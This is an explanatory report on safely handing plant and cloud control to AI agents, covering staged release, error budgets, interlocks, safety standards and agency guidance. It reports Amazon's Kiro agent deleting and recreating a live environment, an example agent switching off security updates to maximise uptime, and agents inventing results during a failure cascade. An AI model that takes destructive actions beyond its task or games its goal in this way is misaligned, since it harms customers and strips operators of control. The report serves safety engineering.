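Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then used past data to check whether the controller was stable and how it responded to problems. Next, they used live data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, they went back to training it. For six months, operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and manually entered the ones they accepted.

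The controller then ran the column directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, no operator took over and the column produced nothing outside its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls from nervous operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. They already had a way to stop it, and a plant should make clear beforehand that the person on shift can use it without asking.

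In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the AI chose targets for ordinary control loops to reach. At Yokkaichi, the AI set the valve positions directly. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant's alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions hold) remained active.

The 35-day run took place in winter, so it could not show how the controller would behave in summer. ENEOS kept the controller running for about a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, before formally adopting it. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control. This figure counts only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant would be smaller.

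By September 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, with no problems that ENEOS attributes to the model. If each day were an independent trial, 35 days without a failure would support an upper limit of about 8% on the share of days with a failure, and four years without one would lower that limit to about 0.2%. The longer record is much stronger evidence of reliability and also puts the system at the top of the readiness scale.

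The sources are less clear about which version of the model produced this record. The 2023 announcement cites as a strength that the same model stayed in use after maintenance changed the plant. Yokogawa's later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the version tested in the trial was not the one used in the years of routine operation.

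### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

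Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Its reply doesn't include how long the interruption lasted or which command took the service down. The Decoder reported that Amazon told the newspaper the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the AI's involvement a coincidence.

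Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to Amazon's AI tools. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later said the claim that it had affected AWS was entirely false.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The engineer's excessive permissions were a dormant fault and, if the newspaper's account is right, the agent activated it by deleting the environment. As Amazon says, a person with the same permissions could have done the same, but it is unclear whether a person would have chosen to delete a working service. Amazon has not published the internal report that might help answer this, though it said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

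An agent can do whatever its login allows, regardless of its instructions. If it uses an engineer's account, it can do everything the engineer can, including actions its job doesn't need. It is safer to give the agent its own account with only the permissions its current task needs, and to remove those permissions when the task ends. Deleting anything would require a separate permission. Google's local control system similarly limits the AI's actions regardless of what the cloud program requests.

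Approval is a further check, and Amazon told CRN that Kiro requests authorisation before acting (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). One of the newspaper's sources described engineers letting the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Someone who approves "fix the billing tool" may not realise that the fix includes deleting it. The approval request should therefore show the exact command, what it will affect and whether anyone can undo it.

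Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems customers use. This brings in someone who did not start the job, but it will work only if reviewers have time to look. The Financial Times later reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that several engineers blamed job cuts for an increase in urgent incidents.

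### What several agents would add

In all three cases, somebody could stop one AI and know what would take over. With several agents, each could stay within its own limits while their combined actions cause a problem. Suppose one agent in a data centre reduces cooling because the computers have little work, while another moves a large computing job there because electricity is cheap. Each action passes its own checks, but together they overheat the room. To prevent this, somebody would have to check the two actions together.

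Permissions combine in a similar way. If an agent that may only read records can ask another agent to delete them, it can in effect delete records. The second agent should check the permissions of whoever made the original request, as well as its own.

The closest published example at an industrial site is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several agents control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, one part of the process at a time (Yokogawa, 2025). In initial results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Yokogawa was still evaluating the system when it announced these figures. It did not say how many agents there are, how they coordinate or what happens when one fails.

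The 2026 supplier announcements concern products, so they do not fill this gap. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes agents that help control system operators resolve issues faster. In November, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its main control system that supports AI control as standard. This should make it easier for plants to connect AI controllers, but it is not evidence that several of them work well together.

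### A release sequence

The three cases suggest giving an agent authority in five steps. These steps combine practices from different operators, none of which published the full sequence.

| Step | What the agent does | Move forward when | Fall back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | It chooses actions for recorded situations | It handles past faults safely and its predictions respond correctly to each setting | It fails a recorded case, so engineers retrain or redesign it |
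| Silent running | It receives live data, but its choices go only to a log | It answers in time and proposes nothing unsafe during normal work, start-ups and sensor faults | It proposes something unsafe, which becomes a new replay case |
| Advice | Operators read its choices and enter the ones they accept | Rejections are rare and engineers understand the reason for each | Rejections increase, or operators accept proposals without reading them |
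| Approved action | It carries out an exact command after a person approves it | Approvers catch deliberately bad test commands, and the plant responds as predicted | A command does more than the approver expected |
| Limited closed loop | It acts alone within narrow limits | It stays within its error budget, so engineers widen one limit at a time | It reaches a stop limit or uses up the budget |

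Replay takes little effort, but past data show only what followed from past decisions. In Luo and colleagues' records, the conventional controller had used many of the same settings throughout, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and load alone. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing a setting. Several such networks can also produce similar predictions, so a confidence filter may not detect the problem.

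The team found it by changing one input at a time. For example, they raised and lowered a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. A plant can run this kind of test before an agent controls any equipment.

Silent running also exposes the agent to late messages, drifting sensors and other flaws in live data. Yokogawa's check on real-time data served much the same purpose. Silent running still cannot show the results of the agent's own decisions, because the operators continue to control the plant. If an agent would have let a tank slowly overfill, the operators' next adjustment corrects the level, and the agent starts again from a plant in normal condition.

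When an agent only gives advice, its choices are still tested on the real process, but only if operators accept them. This happened during the six months of manual entry at Yokkaichi. At Google, operators eventually found that the work of following the advice outweighed its benefit. That is a reason to automate the data entry, but it is not in itself evidence that the agent is ready to act alone.

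The time an agent spends at a step matters less than what happens during it. A dairy could run an agent silently for three months without once having to restart after a power cut. The condition for advancing to the next step should list the situations the agent must have encountered, with a minimum number of each. A simulator or planned exercise can provide the rare ones.

In the limited closed loop, the AI and the old controller can run the plant on alternating days, as Luo and colleagues had them do. This provides an ongoing fair comparison and gives operators regular practice at running the plant without the AI.

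### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period before its operators have to change something. Software companies use it to decide when to stop releasing new features and work on reliability. If *T* is the target success rate and *N* the number of decisions in a period, then

error budget = (1 − *T*) × *N*

Suppose the dairy's scheduling agent makes 400 decisions a month and the dairy wants 99% of them to need no correction. That allows four corrections a month. If there is a fifth, the agent goes back to approved action until engineers have found the cause.

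An agent can use up a small budget by chance alone. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% would make five or more errors in about 37% of months, compared with about 5% of months if its true rate were 0.5%. The agent therefore has to be clearly better than the target, or the dairy will repeatedly demote it because of chance errors.

The same calculation works for time. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If Cost Explorer had such a target, a 13-hour interruption would use up 18 months of its downtime budget. Averaged over 39 regions, however, it would come to only 20 minutes per region and appear to be within budget. A plant with several lines or agents should keep a budget for each one and another for the whole system.

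An error budget suits errors that lose money or time, such as a late batch, but dangerous errors should not have one. The dairy should stop the agent and investigate if it tries even once to send unpasteurised milk to the bottling line, however well it has performed that month.

### Stop limits, fallback and rollback

A budget works over weeks, so the plant also needs limits that act within seconds. An automatic stop limit ends AI control when a measurement passes a set value, the data become too old or the local system rejects too many commands in a row. It should act before the plant's alarms and well before its independent safety systems. For example, if a dairy must keep stored milk at 5 °C or below and an alarm sounds at 4.5 °C, AI control could end at 4 °C, which gives the ordinary controller time to bring the temperature back down.

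AI control should stop automatically but resume only when a person restarts it. If it resumed as soon as the milk reached 3.9 °C, the same bad decision could push the milk back over the limit, and the two controllers would keep replacing each other.

Falling back is harder with several agents. Four agents that can each be on or off have 16 possible combinations, and an agent trained alongside three others may behave badly when one of them stops. A plant could avoid testing every combination by grouping agents that depend on one another and stopping each group together.

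Fallback takes control of the plant away from the AI, while rollback restores an earlier version of the AI. The Yokkaichi team was developing a new model and planned to return to the current one if the new one did not work. Rollback requires keeping the old model together with its settings, limits and permissions. If a plant rents a language model from a cloud provider, the old version may no longer be available, and the plant can then only fall back to ordinary control.

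Neither method reverses what the AI has already done, such as deleting a software environment. Someone needs to keep a separate copy of the environment and practise restoring it beforehand. The dairy should keep requiring human approval for irreversible physical actions, such as draining a tank, even after it trusts the agent with everything else.

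## Government guidance and safety standards for AI in plants

Companies have mostly set their own conditions for letting AI act, but national cyber agencies now publish joint advice. The first document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), came from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In May 2026, agencies from five of those countries, led by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Both documents are advisory. The first covers all kinds of machine learning in plants and utilities, while the second focuses on language-model agents, mostly in office computing.

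### Four principles for operational technology

The December document has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should know how the system can fail and keep the skills to run the plant without it.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** The operator should ask whether established technology would do the job, protect its data, and find out what AI its suppliers have put in their products.
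3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Somebody should be responsible for each system, test it away from production first, and set the level of performance below which the plant returns to non-AI control.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** People should monitor the system and have a way to bypass or replace it.

The firmest advice comes from CISA and its partners, who write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants because they are unreliable and can invent facts. They place predictive models at the operational levels of a plant and language models typically at the business levels, working on data exported from the plant. Köhle and colleagues' agents worked well below the business levels, commanding simulated machines.

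The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay, but they do not ban it. Google's cooling system and the Yokkaichi controller both ran without a human approving each action, but they operated within fixed limits and ordinary control was ready to take over.

The agencies tell operators to compare how often an AI system raises false alarms with how often the real fault occurs, because human oversight depends on alarms that people can believe. Suppose a system checks 1,000 pumps, of which 10 are about to fail. It catches 9 but also flags 5% of the 990 healthy pumps, or about 50. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms are real, so a maintenance crew would soon stop treating them as urgent. The agencies also suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their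 own senses.

### Five kinds of risk from agents

The May document sorts the risks of agents into five categories. Its examples are hypothetical.

| Risk | Main concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs. | An intruder takes over a minor tool, then uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments. |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions only at the start. | A support agent keeps relying on an old authorisation after an intruder has taken over one of its components. |
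| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure. | A small planning flaw overloads the whole system. |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action. | Several agents handle a payment that goes wrong, and their separate logs do not show which one erred. |

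The structural example is a cascade that starts when a flaw in the orchestration makes agents replan repeatedly and pass vague subtasks to one another. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail. Agents then fill the gaps with invented results, which downstream agents accept as true. In this degraded state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool. The tool feeds harmful instructions back into the system, and they spread because the agents trust one another.

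ASD's ACSC and its partners offer no data on how often this happens. Several of the steps resemble events in real systems, such as the logging bug that led a model to write about a nonexistent platform crisis. The sequence is best read as a test case that a plant could try to reproduce in simulation.

To contain a cascade, the agencies recommend separating agents into isolated groups, controlling each handover, and limiting how much computing an agent can use. They also suggest having redundant agents validate one another's output and requiring several agents to approve moderate-risk actions. Requiring several approvals gives less protection than it appears to, because language models often make the same mistakes. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend adding a human approver.

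### Approval, reversibility and failing safely

The May document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped, which may be safer than automating it. It recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in phases, which is consistent with the advice on low-risk tasks if those tasks are the starting point. However, the agencies do not specify what evidence would justify moving beyond them.

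The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise, an agent could classify "drain tank 4" as routine and skip the approval. The agencies want a person to approve actions whose errors would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse, including resetting systems and deleting critical records.

They also advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In a plant, whether an action can be reversed may depend on timing. For example, a dairy can undo a change to Friday's schedule on Thursday, but not after the milk has gone into the wrong tank.

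The May document's default is for an uncertain agent to stop and pass the problem to a person. This works for an invoice, but in a plant stopping can be dangerous, because the milk keeps flowing and the boiler stays hot while the agent waits. The December document's rule of reverting to conventional automation or manual control is better for equipment. If the dairy's agent stops, the PLC should keep holding the pasteuriser at its last approved temperature.

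### Safety integrity levels

Cyber agencies can advise, but safety engineers need a way to judge whether a protective system is good enough. The general standard for this is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level has a band of permitted failure rates, as the software company itemis and the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs set out:

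| SIL | Chance of failure when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often | Highest hourly rate, in years per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 |

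An emergency shutdown valve that acts once in several years belongs in the second column, and a guard that stops a robot whenever somebody steps near the robot belongs in the third.

According to itemis, the SIL failure-rate figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. An agent that has completed 3,000 trials without a failure, and so probably fails less than once in 1,000, therefore does not qualify for SIL 2 or 3 on that record. A mistake in the software or its specification is a systematic fault, present from the start and triggered whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 deals with such faults through requirements on how engineers specify, write and check the software, and these become stricter at each level. Nobody can meet them for a language model in the usual way, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line.

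### AI inside a safety function, and outside it

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, address the functional safety of AI systems in a technical report, TR 5469. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, which are available. No known methods are sufficient for class III technology.

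TR 5469 says deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. It does not classify language models, but a large general-purpose model looks much more like class III.

The second part of the scheme is how close the AI comes to the safety function. The dairy examples are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to decide automatically | A model decides when to shut off the boiler. |
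| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the boiler's pressure sensor. |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically with AI | Engineers use a model to produce the shut-off function. |
| B2 | A development tool, with no such decisions | A model suggests test cases for the shut-off program. |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An agent runs the boiler close to its limit, so the shut-off acts more often. |
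| D | Outside it, and segregated so that it has no effect | An agent orders bottle labels on a separate network. |

At level D, a plant can use any class of AI and apply existing standards to the safety system. At every other level, there is no accepted way to use class III technology. Level C needs the most attention because a company may correctly say that its agent is "not part of the safety system" even though the agent changes how often the safety system has to work.

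### Unfinished standards and EU law

TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is in preparation. TR 5469 only describes methods, but the first part of TS 22440 will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the scope as AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The third part will contain worked examples. It was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

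IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, is also under revision. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists it as "in development". The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The draft scope of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, includes class I software, and includes class II software only in combination with the extra requirements of TS 22440. It provides no such route for class III software, although the hardware running it can still have a safety integrity level (SIL). The new edition will therefore allow some AI in safety functions, but probably not a language-model agent.

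The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets binding requirements for machines sold in the EU and their safety components. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. If a component uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, an outside body must assess it before sale.

The AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its examples include water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control systems in cloud computing centres. An agent that only cuts a data centre's cooling costs would probably fall outside this category. The dairy's AI probably would too, although the dairy's machines could come under the rules for machinery. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its critical-infrastructure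 rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, so operators should confirm which date is in force.

### How much credit a barrier earns

Engineers often use layers-of-protection analysis to decide how reliable a safety function must be. They estimate how often a dangerous event would start, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each independent barrier fails to stop it.

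Suppose the dairy's orchestrator orders the cleaning of tank 4 while the tank is full of milk. If nothing intervened, caustic cleaning fluid would run into the milk. Suppose this happens once a year, and there are two barriers. An AI checker reviews each command and misses 1 bad command in 10. Behind it, an interlock keeps the cleaning valve shut while the tank holds liquid, and fails 1 time in 100. Contamination then occurs

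1 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year

or once in 1,000 years on average.

Now suppose that the checker runs on the same model as the orchestrator. Whatever led the model to think that tank 4 was empty may lead the checker to think so too. The figure of 1 in 10 came from bad commands in general, but the checker has to stop the ones that this model produces. A cautious engineer would give it no credit:

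1 per year × 1 × 1/100 = 1/100 per year

The expected rate is now ten times higher, with every component still in place.

A checker that shares a model will catch some bad commands, so giving it no credit may be too strict. If it stopped 5% of them, which was the repair rate of the same-model checker in Dastidar's spreadsheet test, the dairy's figure would improve only to once in 105 years. The dairy should measure its own checker on bad commands that its orchestrator has issued.

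The interlock must also be independent. If a stuck level sensor causes the orchestrator to wrongly register the tank as empty, an interlock that reads the same sensor will open the valve. Neither barrier protects against this failure, so contamination happens as often as the sensor causes this error.

To get back to once in 1,000 years, the dairy could improve the interlock tenfold or add a different kind of barrier, such as a conductivity meter that detects caustic in the milk line and diverts the flow. If the meter failed independently 1 time in 10, it would provide the tenfold reduction in risk that the dairy had wrongly credited to the AI checker.

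### One command, four ways to go wrong

The calculation covers only dangers that somebody has already identified. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend identifying dangers with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue that the risks of agent systems often come from interactions between parts, which inspecting each part separately will miss.

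STPA has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw who controls what, ask how each command could be unsafe, and then look for causes. In the third step they take each command and consider four cases. For the orchestrator's command "clean tank 4", the result might look like this:

| The command is | What happens | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The tank holds milk, and caustic runs into it. | The cleaning valve opens only if an independent switch shows that the tank is empty. |
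| Not given | The next batch goes into a dirty tank. | The filling valve stays locked until the controller has recorded a complete clean. |
| Given too early or too late | The last milk is still draining, or residue has dried on and the normal cycle no longer removes it. | The controller waits for the outlet flow to stop, and calls for a longer cycle after a set time. |
| Stopped too soon | The orchestrator moves on before the final rinse, leaving caustic in the tank. | Once started, the controller finishes the cycle, and a sensor checks the rinse water. |

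The failure in the second row is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong when an agent fails to act. An approval step would not help, since there is no command to approve. The locked filling valve helps because a missing command then causes a delay that somebody will notice.

In the last step, the analysts ask why the orchestrator might give the command wrongly. For example, the stock agent might report the tank as empty when it closes the batch record, an hour before the milk leaves. STPA is good at finding causes like this, where both agents work as designed and a test of either one alone would find no fault.

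It does not estimate how often any of this happens, so a plant needs something like the layers-of-protection calculation as well. It also takes time, since four agents with ten commands each would give 160 cases to consider, even before combinations. A plant could reasonably start with the commands that move something physical.

### Can a conventional system confine an unpredictable one?

A serious objection to applying these standards to agents is that a SIL would be meaningless for them, because the standards assume that engineers can specify what software should do and then check that it does it. TR 5469 lists the ways in which AI breaks this assumption. There may be no specification to test against, tests can cover only a small part of the possible inputs, and behaviour can drift. Continuous learning makes the problem worse because the system moves away from the version that engineers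 tested.

The usual answer to these problems is to keep the agent outside the safety function. The standards then apply to the interlock, which is simple enough to specify and test, and the agent does not have to be predictable. TR 5469 describes two arrangements of this kind. In one, a monitor switches to a conventional backup controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. In the other, a supervisor restricts the agent's output to a safe range, as the fixed limits at Yokkaichi did.

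The reply is right about the interlock on tank 4, but checking each command may be too late when a process responds slowly. If a reactor takes ten minutes to cool, a command can look harmless now and make overheating unavoidable later. The supervisor then has to act while the process can still reach a safe state, which requires a reliable model of the process. Very tight limits avoid the problem but, as TR 5469 notes, the AI may then do little more than follow the limiter.

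The other difficulty is how often the agent triggers the safety system. If human operators tried to clean a full tank once in ten years and the agent tries once a year, contamination would be ten times as frequent with the same interlock. This puts the agent at usage level C, not level D, even if it is described as "confined".

A plant can deal with this by assuming nothing about the agent's behaviour and choosing the interlock from the per-hour column of the SIL table, as though bad commands arrived constantly. The accident rate then depends on how often the interlock fails, because a bad command will soon follow any failure. A SIL 3 interlock would fail dangerously no more than about once in 1,140 years, however badly the agent behaved. It costs more than a SIL 1 interlock, and the extra cost belongs in the business case for the agent.

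The agent must also be unable to change the interlock's settings, and every dangerous outcome needs a sensor that can detect it and a barrier that can stop it. If a plant can meet those conditions, I think the reply answers the objection with respect to injury and contamination.

An interlock does not prevent ordinary losses, such as those from an agent scheduling the wrong product all week. For errors of that kind, the dairy still has to rely on testing, error budgets and people who check the work.
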